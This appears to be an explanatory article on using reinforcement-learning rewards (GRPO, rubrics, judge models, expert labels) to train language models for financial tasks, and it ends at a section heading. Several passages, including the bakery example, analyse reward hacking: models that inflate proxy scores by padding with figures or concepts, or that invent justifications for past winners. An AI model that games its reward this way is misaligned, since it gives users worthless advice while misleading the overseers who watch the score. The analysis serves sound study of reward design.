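# Training language models for financial judgment with reward signals, and checking that the reward measures the judgment intended

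## What a reward does in training, and why financial judgment is hard to score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its outputs and adjusting the program so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have used it to make models follow instructions and to make them better at mathematics and programming. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied it to financial tasks, including filtering news for investors, advising businesses, picking stocks, forecasting events and building portfolios. Each of these uses requires a way to score outputs, and in finance it is seldom obvious what the score should be.

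### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a rule that turns an input into a probability for each possible output.

In each round of training, the software gives the policy a prompt, the policy writes several complete answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update changes the policy's parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, writes the update as the direction in which to shift the parameters to make a given answer more likely, multiplied by a number for how good that answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely and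 a negative number makes it less likely, regardless of why the answer was good or bad.

A raw reward works badly as that second factor. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, then every answer carries a positive number, and the update pushes up bad answers along with good ones, only less hard. It helps to compare each answer with what the policy usually manages on the same prompt. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate that usual level. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found a cheaper way in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

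Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i. Suppose a model writes four pieces of advice for the same shop, and the rewards come out at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75, so the differences from it are 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.25. Their squares add up to 0.09, a quarter of that is 0.0225, and the square root, 0.15, is the standard deviation. Dividing gives advantages of 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. The update raises the probability of the first piece of advice, raises the middle two a little, and pushes the last one down hardest of all. (Some software divides the 0.09 by three instead of four, which makes the advantages slightly smaller. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) spells out the version with four.)

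Subtracting 0.4 from every reward, so that the group reads 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, does not change the advantages. The policy moves toward the best of four poor answers as strongly as toward the best of four good ones. Shrinking the spread to a twentieth of its size, with rewards of 0.76, 0.755, 0.755 and 0.74, also leaves the advantages at 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. If those tiny differences are noise in the scoring, the noise affects the update as strongly as a real difference in quality would. The group contributes nothing only when all the scores are identical, and this is true however many of the answers are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out this weakness.

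*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, objects that dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts on which the model's answers are already nearly all right or nearly all wrong. With eight answers scored 1 or 0, a seven-to-one split has a standard deviation of 0.33 and an even split has one of 0.5, so the division roughly triples the differences in the uneven group but only doubles them in the even one. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but skips the division. Another, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer got the same score, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. Both variants fix the arithmetic, but if the reward puts the four pieces of advice in the wrong order, all three methods will train the model on that order.

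Assigning credit within an answer is also difficult, because GRPO in its usual form gives every token the same advantage. If an investment memo gives one sound reason and three invented ones, and the stock happens to rise, training reinforces the whole memo. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces this difficulty to rewards that arrive only at the end of an answer, and contrasts them with rewards for each step of the reasoning. Step rewards give more frequent feedback, but someone has to score each step.

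### The KL penalty

GRPO limits how far a single update can move an answer's probability. Most versions also penalize the policy for how far it has moved in total from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training began. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

Suppose the reference model answers a question with "buy" half the time and "hold" half the time, and the trained policy has moved to 90% "buy" and 10% "hold". The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the policy had not changed. Training multiplies the divergence by a weight, β, and subtracts the result from the objective. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04; *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same company's later work on reasoning, set it at 0.001. In this example, those settings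 give penalties of about 0.015 and 0.0004, compared with advantages of around 1. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

The usual reason for the penalty is that a scoring procedure is most trustworthy on text resembling what the model wrote at the start, and less so as the text becomes strange. There is some direct evidence that the penalty matters. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026) trained a business adviser at the software company Intuit and found that the policy drifted without it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that, when rewards were rare and came only at the end, GRPO without the penalty got worse as training went on. However, *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without the penalty because a second model would not fit in memory.

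The penalty measures distance and nothing else. A move toward better advice costs as much as an equally large move toward padding.

### Judgments without an answer key

The sum 17 × 24 has one right answer, 408, which a short program can check and which does not depend on who is asking. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model put its final answer in a fixed place and a rule compared it with the known solution. Accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But this kind of reward does not measure whether the model should have left a question unanswered. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a set of factual questions, DeepSeek's earlier model left 480 unanswered and the reasoning model only 81, with modest accuracy on the questions it newly attempted.

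Financial judgment covers decisions that lack one or more of the features that make a sum easy to score. For example, one *Financial Times* headline was about President Trump insisting that Greenland is his, and another was about US shares falling after he threatened new tariffs on China. Both mix politics and money, but investors at Bridgewater count only the tariff story as relevant, according to Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026. They find such decisions trivial to make but hard to explain. An expert knows the answer, but nobody has a rule for checking it.

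Advice to a business is even harder to score. If an owner asks how to raise gross profit, dozens of different replies might be reasonable. Records show what similar owners did, but as Ben Shoham and colleagues note, those owners acted under constraints and with incomplete information, so their decisions are poor models to copy. And nobody observes the profit an owner would have made by following advice they ignored.

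Stock picking has nearly the opposite problem. The market supplies a number for every choice, and anyone can verify it, but *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such rewards as verifiable but noisy. Suppose a stock picker's true average advantage over the index is half a percentage point over ten days, with a standard deviation of six points. If the results follow a bell curve, each pick has about a 53% chance of beating the index. It would take about 576 independent picks for an average advantage of that size to be two standard errors above zero. A single ten-day return is therefore very weak evidence of whether the reasoning behind a pick was good.

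Probability forecasts are also hard to score, because a single outcome doesn't show whether the probability was right. If a model gives a 70% chance of an interest rate cut and the cut comes, a forecaster who said 95% might have been overconfident and lucky. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) scores each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), but this score only becomes informative over many events.

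The right answer also depends on the investor's mandate, the stated preferences over return, risk and cost. Two investors who agree on every forecast may still need different portfolios because one is about to retire and the other can wait thirty years. Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* that a program can maximise its reward accurately and still follow preferences other than the investor's.

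### What the designer wants, what the reward says, what the model learns

That warning depends on distinguishing the behaviour the designer intends, the reward as written, and the behaviour the model ends up with. A mismatch can arise between the first and second or between the second and third, and the two mismatches have different remedies.

Suppose a designer wants a news filter to pick out stories that would change a professional investor's view. The reward is 1 when the filter agrees with a human label and 0 otherwise, but the labelers have marked every story that names a large company as relevant. The filter therefore learns to flag company names. It has learned its reward perfectly, but the reward is misspecified. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified if it fails to rank outputs as the designer's true objective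 would.

Suppose that the labels are excellent, but every important central-bank story in the training set concerned the US Federal Reserve. The filter learns to look for the words "Federal Reserve" and later misses a surprise from the European Central Bank. The reward would correctly give that miss a zero, so the failure is in what the filter learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title phrase for cases like this, in which a program competently pursues the wrong goal even though its designers specified the right one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a well-known example from a video game. The program was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Learning can also fail for more ordinary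 reasons, such as stopping training too early or having too little data.

The two faults can look the same from outside, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) acknowledges, and a model can have both. Scoring the bad output with the reward as written can help tell them apart. If the score is high, the reward needs rewriting. If it is low, the reward may be fine and the model needs more or broader training. The distinction matters because more training on a misspecified reward makes the model better at the wrong thing. In the simulated markets of Tavakoli and colleagues, extra data reduced the learning error but could not restore a term that the reward had omitted.

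### Proxies and reward hacking

Nearly every reward for financial judgment is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended behaviour. Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not improve that behaviour, or that make it worse.

A designer might want a model to give advice that raises a bakery's profit. She cannot measure future profit during training, but she has noticed that careful advisers quote the accounts, so she gives a reward of 0.25 for each figure an answer cites, up to a maximum of 1. The model writes two answers. The first points out that the monthly flour bill has risen from $4,000 to $5,200 and tells the owner to get rival quotes this week. It cites two figures and earns 0.5. The second lists the bakery's revenue, rent, wages and flour bill, then suggests keeping an eye on costs. Its four figures earn 1. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard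 deviation is 0.25, so the useful answer has an advantage of −1 and the useless one has an advantage of +1. Over thousands of such prompts, the average reward climbs toward its maximum while the advice becomes worthless, and anyone watching only the reward would think training had gone well.

The update rule can produce this kind of reward hacking without any intention to cheat. The designer's choice was reasonable, because human advisers' letters that contain figures are probably also written with more care. Optimisation breaks that correlation by favouring any text that scores well, whatever the reason. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues describe the typical course: the proxy and real quality rise together early in training, then stop doing so under stronger optimisation.

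Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They prove that, across all policies that choose their actions by probabilities, two rewards can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for restricted sets of policies, but because there is no general guarantee, a designer should still examine how a proxy behaves under the training actually planned.

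In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and avoided learned scoring models altogether, having found them vulnerable to hacking. For general conversation, which rules could not score, the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. Objective measures such as market returns give less protection in finance. Sun and colleagues warn that models trained on returns alone memorise past winners and invent justifications for them. The sources of reward in financial work differ mainly in where the score diverges from the judgment it is meant to measure.

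| Source of reward | What the number literally measures | What the designer hopes it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Agreement with the label an expert gave the same item | The ability to tell what matters to an investor |
| Rubric scores | The share of written criteria that a judge, usually another language model, marks as met | Advice that would help the business |
| Market returns | The gain or loss on the chosen stocks, often relative to an index, over a fixed period | Skill in choosing stocks from the evidence available |
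| Forecast scores | The distance between a stated probability and what happened | Well-informed and honest uncertainty |
| Risk-adjusted utility | Return minus a charge for variability and sometimes for trading costs | Decisions that fit the investor's mandate |

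## Rewarding agreement with expert labels and known answers

The simplest reward for a financial question is 1 if the model's answer matches a stored answer and 0 otherwise. This works for exam questions and calculations from a company's accounts. It also works for matters of taste, such as which news deserves an investor's time, if an expert has labeled each item. What the model learns depends on who supplied the answers and how many are wrong.

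### Finance questions with one right answer

Liu, Guo and colleagues, mainly at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, published an early version of the recipe in March 2025 as *Fin-R1*. They trained a small open model from Alibaba in two stages. To prepare the data, they had the much larger DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning and answers for finance questions, discarded wrong answers and poor reasoning, and kept 60,091 examples in Chinese and English. The small model first learned to imitate these examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then trained it with GRPO on questions with known answers, including hard ones that the filter had removed from the first stage.

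The reward in the GRPO stage had two parts. An output earned one point for format if it put its reasoning inside one pair of markers and its answer inside another, with nothing outside them. It earned a second point if its answer agreed with the stored one. Another language model, Qwen2.5-Max, judged whether the two agreed, because exact matching would, for example, reject an answer of 13.12% when the stored answer is 13.1%. The format point matters mostly at the start of training, because it no longer affects the advantages once every output in a group earns it.

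On five financial tests, the untrained model averaged 65.6. GRPO alone raised that to 67.8, imitation alone to 71.9, and the two together to 75.2. Imitation therefore produced most of the gain, and GRPO added another 3.3 points. The gains were largest on numerical questions about financial reports, where scores rose from 60 to 76 on one test and from 66 to 85 on another. On a test called Ant-Finance, the finished model scored 81, four points below the model it started from.

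GRPO alone also produced a lot of incoherent text. When asked for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, the model wrote a string of financial terms with the words "apple banana" near the start, and gave 4 where the answer was 10. Liu and colleagues blame a reward that doesn't assess the reasoning. Their example is weak evidence for that, since the answer was also wrong and would have received no reward for accuracy. On the same question, the model trained only by imitation correctly divided a share price of 40 yuan by earnings of 4 yuan a share to get 10, but then reported the ratio as 100. A reward for the final answer gives both outputs zero, although the second model's only error was in reporting its result.

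### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of the reasoning, so it can tell those two outputs apart. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues built one for finance in *Fin-PRM* (August 2025). They took multiple-choice questions from CFLUE, a Chinese financial benchmark that includes an expert's explanation for each question. They had DeepSeek-R1 write step-by-step solutions and kept 3,000 of them, all for questions that a smaller model answered correctly only when it reasoned.

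Each step label combines three automatic scores between 0 and 1. For the importance score, a small mathematics model continues the solution from that step eight times, and the score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. For the quality score, a large model, Qwen3-235B, rates how coherent and logical the step is. For the accuracy score, the same large model gives two yes-or-no verdicts, on whether the step is a valid move toward the known answer and whether its facts agree with the expert's explanation. No expert marked the individual steps, so the experts influence the step labels only through their answers and explanations.

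Zhu and colleagues combine the three scores leniently, using a weighted average in which higher scores get more weight, and label the step good if the result is above 0.5. Suppose that none of the eight continuations reaches the right answer, that the large model rates the step's quality at 0.9, and that its two verdicts split, for an accuracy score of 0.5. A plain average would be 0.47, and the step would fail. But the weights are proportional to e⁰, e⁰·⁹ and e⁰·⁵, or 1, 2.46 and 1.65, so the weighted average is 0.59 and the step passes because of its high quality score.

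Each whole solution gets a label too, since a chain of plausible steps can still end in a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the solution earns up to 1.5 more in proportion to the share of relevant financial concepts it mentions. It passes if the total is above 1.25. The researchers wanted to mark down correct answers with little financial grounding. If a question has six relevant concepts, though, a correct answer that mentions one of them scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and fails, while a wrong answer that mentions all six scores 1.5 and passes. The researchers added this label partly to prevent reward hacking, but a model can exploit it by naming more concepts.

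Reinforcement learning combined the process reward with a plain reward for the correct answer, which limits the damage a flawed process reward can do. The resulting model correctly answered 70.5% of CFLUE questions and 62.8% of questions on a second benchmark, FinQA. That was 3.3 percentage points better than training on final answers alone. A process reward model built for mathematics did worse, and accuracy under it fell sharply late in training. Because these results measure only final answers, they show that finance-specific step rewards helped the model reach correct answers, but not whether its reasoning became sounder.

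### Teaching a model what Bridgewater's investors want to read

The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model to sort its investors' reading. Unlike exam questions, this work had no answer key, so Bridgewater had to make one. Five researchers at its AIA Labs wrote up the work, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in June 2026. The researchers chose six tasks from an investor's daily routine.

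| Task | What the model must decide |
|---|---|
| Financial articles | Whether an article is relevant to a senior investment professional |
| Central bank documents | Whether a document signals the direction of future interest rate changes |
| Research documents | Whether a document helps to answer an investor's question |
| Recurring and one-off content | Whether a document is all repeated boilerplate or also has new analysis, and on which page the new analysis ends |
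| Document truncation | Where the boilerplate begins in a document |
| Email truncation | Where the boilerplate begins in an email |

The main measure was accuracy, the percentage of documents on which the model agreed with Bridgewater's investors. Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by the firm's experts raised this to the mid-70s. One useful change was to sort news into three groups instead of two: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A small company's stock market listing, for example, is financial news but too minor to interest an investor who follows whole economies. Automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise accuracy further. The best commercial model reached 78.2%, short of the 80% or more that the investors wanted before they would trust a system in their daily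 work.

To train their own model, the researchers first bought labels from outside vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on those labels did poorly, and when the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that the labels were often wrong. Having experts relabel everything would have cost too much. Thinking Machines describes the cheaper scheme they used instead. The researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent an expert each document where the model's answer differed from the label. They reasoned that if a model fails to reproduce a label it was trained on, either the case is hard or the label is wrong. They cleaned the training data this way and measured final accuracy on a separate test set.

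They trained Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, using GRPO. The write-up does not define the reward exactly, but the tasks imply that the model was rewarded for matching the label. Accuracy rose from 44.8% before training to 73.5%, still below the investors' threshold. Three changes to the training recipe raised it to 84.7%.

The researchers tried training on one task after another, mixing all six tasks in every batch (the set of examples behind each update), and rotating through the tasks with one task per batch. Rotation worked best. They also changed how training accounts for the answers being written by a slightly older copy of the model. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the older copy wrote it. The researchers switched to a method called CISPO, which caps this ratio, and set different upper and lower limits.

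They also added on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model assigns probabilities to the student's own answers. The student loses reward where its probabilities are higher than the teacher's:

r = reward − β × average of (log student probability − log teacher probability)

advantage = r − average r

Suppose the student gives each token of a correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives each one 0.4. The difference in logs is 0.69, so with β at an illustrative 0.1, the reward drops from 1 to 0.93. This works much like the KL penalty, but the penalty is part of the reward. The method also omits the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The teacher starts as the untrained model. Every 20 steps, the current student replaces the teacher only if the student has just reached a new best accuracy on validation data, examples set aside for checking progress.

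Thinking Machines also reports the results when the researchers left out one part of the recipe at a time. The table includes F1, a score from 0 to 100% that is higher when a model finds more of the relevant documents and flags fewer irrelevant ones.

| Training | Average accuracy, six tasks | Average F1, three relevance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| Plain GRPO | 73.5% | 89.0% |
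| Final recipe | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Final recipe without task rotation | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| Final recipe without CISPO and its limits | 74.6% | 90.6% |
| Final recipe without distillation | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| Final recipe with a teacher that never changes | 81.6% | 89.4% |

Removing any one of rotation, CISPO or distillation returns accuracy to roughly the level of plain GRPO. The three drops add up to about 35 points, yet the three changes together gained only 11. Taken literally, this means any two of the changes add almost no accuracy without the third. That could be a real interaction, or some of it could be luck, since the researchers report one figure for each version and no repeated runs. The evidence that the full recipe beat plain GRPO is much clearer than the evidence about which part was responsible.

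The F1 scores also suggest that most of the improvement over plain GRPO came from the three tasks that involve finding where content ends or boilerplate begins. If accuracy on the three relevance tasks was close to F1, the average on the other three rose from about 58% under plain GRPO to 76% under the final recipe, while the relevance tasks gained only four points. This inference is rough, because F1 and accuracy can differ a good deal when most documents are relevant. If it is right, plain GRPO had already taught the model most of what it learned about relevance.

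### The comparison with commercial models

The trained model scored 84.7%, against 78.2% for the best commercial model tested, which means it made 29.8% fewer mistakes. It also cost 13.8 times less to run per task, not counting the experts' time or the cost of training. Thinking Machines lists GPT 5.2, GPT 5.4 and unspecified versions of Claude and Gemini among the models tested. The best commercial model was GPT 5.5, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*.

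The 78.2% is a result for models available in mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since. On November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon held the top two places on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a benchmark of financial analysts' tasks, with 69.5% and 68.6%. Those tasks differ from Bridgewater's, so the scores do not show how well the newer models would sort its documents. The researchers also concluded that newer models were barely improving at this work, partly because GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 and was only slightly more accurate, but a comparison of two neighbouring versions is weak evidence of a trend.

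The comparison also gave the trained model an advantage that general ability could not supply. It had learned from thousands of Bridgewater's answers, or at least from vendors' answers that Bridgewater had partly corrected, while the commercial models had only instructions. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* attributes the commercial models' failure to the right answers never having been public. If so, the gap mostly measures how much of the firm's taste its experts could not put into a prompt. That is useful to a firm deciding whether to collect labels, but it is weak evidence of which model understands finance better.

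Both companies also gain from the result. The researchers trained the model on Tinker, Thinking Machines' commercial training service, and PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* describes the Bridgewater project as its most prominent proof of concept. The team chose the tasks, supplied the answer key and wrote the prompts for the competing models. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a firm considering the same purchase should run the comparison on its own documents.

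### Wrong labels that nobody reviews

The labelling scheme sends an expert only the documents on which the model and the label disagree, so the expert never rechecks a wrong label that the model has learned to reproduce.

Suppose the vendors label 10,000 documents and get 2,000 wrong. Of those mistakes, 800 are random slips, and 1,200 come from a habit of marking every stock market listing as relevant, however small. The habit is easy to learn, so the trained model repeats all 1,200 of those mistakes. The slips follow no pattern, and the model disagrees with 700 of them. It also gets 500 hard but correctly labelled documents wrong. The experts review the 1,200 documents where the model and the label disagree, and correct 700 labels. The error rate falls from 20% to 13%, but 1,200 of the 1,300 remaining mistakes come from the same habit. The next model will learn it even more cleanly because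 most of the random slips are gone.

Longer training makes the model miss more labelling errors. A big model that sees the same documents many times can also memorise the random slips, and then it disagrees with almost none of the labels. Training on half the documents and checking the other half would prevent this memorising, but the model would still learn the vendors' habit from either half.

A better remedy is to have experts label a random sample of the documents on which the model and the vendors agree. In the example, 1,300 of these 8,800 documents have wrong labels, so a sample of 200 should contain about 30 mistakes. Most would involve small listings, and an expert would quickly see the pattern. Thinking Machines does not report such a check.

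How much any remaining label mistakes affect the 84.7% accuracy depends on who labelled the test set. If Bridgewater's investors judged every test document themselves, any mistakes the model learned from the vendors' labels have already lowered its score. If the test labels came from vendors and went through the same partial review, the model would get credit for repeating the vendors' mistakes. The study defines accuracy as agreement with the investors, which suggests the first case, but it does not describe how they labelled the test documents.

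### What agreement measures

Even with perfect labels, this reward measures how often a model agrees with one firm's investors about what to read. The Thinking Machines study does not test whether those investors then make better decisions. Bridgewater's copy of the study includes a legal notice that the firm does not claim any account will earn returns like those shown. The notice is standard in the industry, but it is also accurate here because neither the reward nor the test involved a portfolio or trade.

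The study doesn't report how often the investors agree with one another, which makes the model's score of 84.7% hard to interpret. If two Bridgewater investors gave the same answer on only 85% of documents, the model would already match an investor about as well as a colleague does, and training it further might only teach it one person's quirks. If they agreed on 98%, the model would still be making many mistakes that no investor would make. The 80% threshold reflects what the investors would tolerate on average, but it doesn't separate missing a central bank surprise from the less serious mistake of letting a dull article through.

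Rewarding agreement also limits what the model can learn. Bridgewater says it wants to build an artificial investor that can match or exceed its human experts. A model trained on their labels might beat any one of them by being more consistent, since people get tired and skim. But suppose the investors habitually ignore shipping news, and shipping delays turn out to predict inflation. A model that flags a story about these delays gets a reward of 0, and training makes it less likely to flag the next one.

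The same reward would also produce a different model at a firm whose experts label differently. For example, a fund that buys small companies would want to see the minor stock market listings that Bridgewater's investors consider uninteresting, so it would need labels from its own experts to train a filter that keeps them.

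## Scoring open-ended financial advice with a rubric and a judge model

Bridgewater's experts could label documents because each task had only a few possible answers. A business owner's request for advice can have many good answers, so a reward for matching one stored reply would give almost all of them a zero.

Owners' past decisions are poor training targets too. If a bakery's flour bill jumps and the owner keeps her supplier because she has no time to look for another, a model trained on her records would learn to recommend doing nothing. Ben Shoham and colleagues, whose study for Intuit came out in August 2026, rejected imitation for this reason. They also considered expert-written advice too expensive to collect in quantity. Instead, they wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for good advice, and had a second language model, the judge, check each answer against it.

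### The reward in Intuit's study

The policy receives a goal and a summary of one business's finances, including its suppliers, products and recent trends. Throughout the study, the goal was gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what the business sells). The policy writes one recommendation in JSON, with the reasoning behind it and an estimate of its effect. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then marks each of eleven criteria as met or not met.

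| Aspect | Criteria | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Following the advice would not seriously harm the business | Failure sets the score to 0 |
| Specificity | Cites a number from the records; names a particular supplier, account or item | 0.1 each |
| Actionability | The owner can act on it immediately, without further analysis | 0.1 |
| Data grounding | Every stated fact comes from the records | 0.1 |
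| Reasoning | Identifies a pattern or anomaly that is not obvious; acknowledges the main risk | 0.1 each |
| Impact | Quantifies the expected effect; bases the estimate on a figure in the records; gets the direction right | 0.1 each |
| Relevance | Targets an item that can materially move the goal | 0.1 |

The reward is:

quality = 0 if the advice is unsafe, otherwise (quality criteria met) ÷ 10

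reward = quality − length penalty

The length penalty is zero until the reasoning reaches a soft limit, then rises linearly to 0.2 at a hard limit. Reasoning that ends halfway between the limits lowers the reward by 0.1, as much as failing one criterion. If the software can't read the output, the reward is −0.5.

With these numbers, harmful advice in valid JSON scores higher than excellent advice in broken JSON. That makes sense for training, since a product can't use an answer it can't parse, but it means the reward depends on formatting as well as the quality of the advice.

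The safety criterion has a large effect on the advantages within a group. Suppose that the policy writes 12 recommendations, of which 11 score 0.9 and one is unsafe and scores 0. The mean is 0.825 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the unsafe answer has an advantage of −3.3 and the others have 0.3 each. This strongly discourages unsafe advice, provided that the judge detects it. An unsafe answer that the judge misses can earn full marks, and a bold but sound answer that it wrongly flags scores 0. A mistake on any other criterion changes the reward by only 0.1.

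### How much relevance counts

Because the ten quality criteria count equally, an answer can be wrong about what matters and still score well. Suppose the bakery also buys ribbon for its cake boxes, and the price has risen from $20 to $40 a month. One answer recommends switching to a cheaper ribbon. It names the supplier, points out the price rise, estimates a saving of $240 a year and warns that the boxes may look plainer. It meets nine criteria and scores 0.9, even though it fails on relevance because $240 a year can't materially change the bakery's profit.

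Another answer tells the owner to get quotes from rival mills before paying the next flour bill. It points out that the bill has risen by 30% while sales have stayed flat, and warns that cheaper flour may bake differently. It says profit should rise but doesn't estimate by how much, so it fails two criteria, quantifying the effect and basing the estimate on the records, even though the owner could work out a rough figure from the bill. The answer scores 0.8. If these were the only two answers in a group, the ribbon advice would get an advantage of +1 and the flour advice −1.

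Giving relevance the weight of three ordinary criteria would reverse the order. The ribbon advice would earn 9 of 12 points (0.75) and the flour advice 10 of 12 (0.83). Experts set such weights in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,100 finance and law tasks from Scale AI. Each criterion carries a whole number between −10 and 10. A weight of 8 or more marks something without which the answer fails, 1 to 3 marks an optional improvement, and negative weights mark faults. When independent experts reviewed the criteria, agreement on their validity was 93.9%.

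### Training against the judge

Ben Shoham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, using GRPO with 12 recommendations per prompt. They replaced real supplier, account and product names in the records with invented ones, which protected customers and kept the text natural.

The researchers added two penalties after failures in early runs. The KL penalty, with β at 0.001, stopped the policy from drifting. They added the length penalty because the reasoning kept growing until the policy no longer produced usable JSON. Outputs were limited to 8,000 tokens, so the reasoning may have used up the space needed for the recommendation. None of the ten quality criteria penalizes length, and an extra paragraph of reasoning might help an answer meet one more of them.

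The researchers then had the same judge score advice for 500 businesses kept out of training. Each model advised every business five times.

| Model | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 9.514 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.982 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.712 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.457 |

Training raised the average score by 1.06 points. A model that had always omitted the main risk could gain nearly as much by adding one sentence about it. The study doesn't break down the gain by criterion, so training could have improved the choice of advice, its presentation or both. The trained model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.15 points, or about one extra criterion met in every seven recommendations.

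The larger difficulty is that Claude Opus 4.5 supplied both the training reward and the test scores. If it marks a habit too generously, that habit would raise the score in both training and testing, whether or not it helps a business owner. Testing on new businesses rules out memorised answers, but it can't rule out this bias. The narrow confidence interval around the trained model's score, 9.505 to 9.524, can't rule out this bias either, because it only measures how much the average might vary if the researchers repeated the test with the same judge.

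Ben Shoham and colleagues also conclude that the scores show training achieved its objective. They add that a Claude judge may favour advice from Claude models, in which case the scores would understate their own model's lead. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found such bias in *FrontierFinance*, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, and excluded Claude Sonnet 4.6 from one comparison because it favoured its own work as a judge. But the Intuit policy's adaptation to its judge has the opposite effect on its lead, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The Intuit team left evaluation by financial experts to future work and based its main comparison on estimates from business records.

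### Turning a hundred expert judgments into a rubric

A developer can reduce the risk of rewarding the wrong things by comparing the rubric with experts' judgments before training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at the investment company Vanguard, describes a method for doing this. They applied it to a narrower task than giving advice, in which a model rewrites a user's question as a search query so that a search system finds the right documents. For example, the model might turn "What happens if I take money out of my IRA at 55?" into "IRA early withdrawal penalty age 55".

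The researchers choose about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites, including both altered and copied questions, and both successful and failed searches. An expert grades each pair from 0 to 2 according to whether the retrieved documents answer the question, and explains the grade under four headings. The researchers turn these explanations into instructions for a judge model, which also scores each heading from 0 to 2. The weights are 0.35 for preserving what the user wants to know, 0.25 each for being specific and for keeping names, dates and other key terms, and 0.15 for clean wording.

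If the IRA query above earns full marks under every heading, its rubric score is 1. The vaguer query "retirement withdrawals" might earn 1 for preserving the question, 0 for key terms, 0 for being specific and 2 for clean wording, giving a score of 0.35 × ½ + 0.15 = 0.325.

The researchers then validate the rubric before training the model. They check that the judge's scores separate strong rewrites from weak ones and rank them in the order the experts preferred. This check could catch a mistake like the one in the ribbon example with little effort. If experts consistently prefer the flour advice but the rubric doesn't score it higher, the weights need changing.

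The validation in this study is weaker than it sounds because the experts' labels, which Bansal and colleagues call held out, belong to the same 100 pairs whose explanations shaped the rubric. The examples in the judge's instructions also came from that set. The study doesn't report how often the rubric and the experts agreed. Writing the rubric from 60 pairs and testing it on the other 40 would be more convincing. Even then, if the rubric and the experts agreed on 34 of the 40 pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere between 74% and 96%.

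### How closely judges agree with experts

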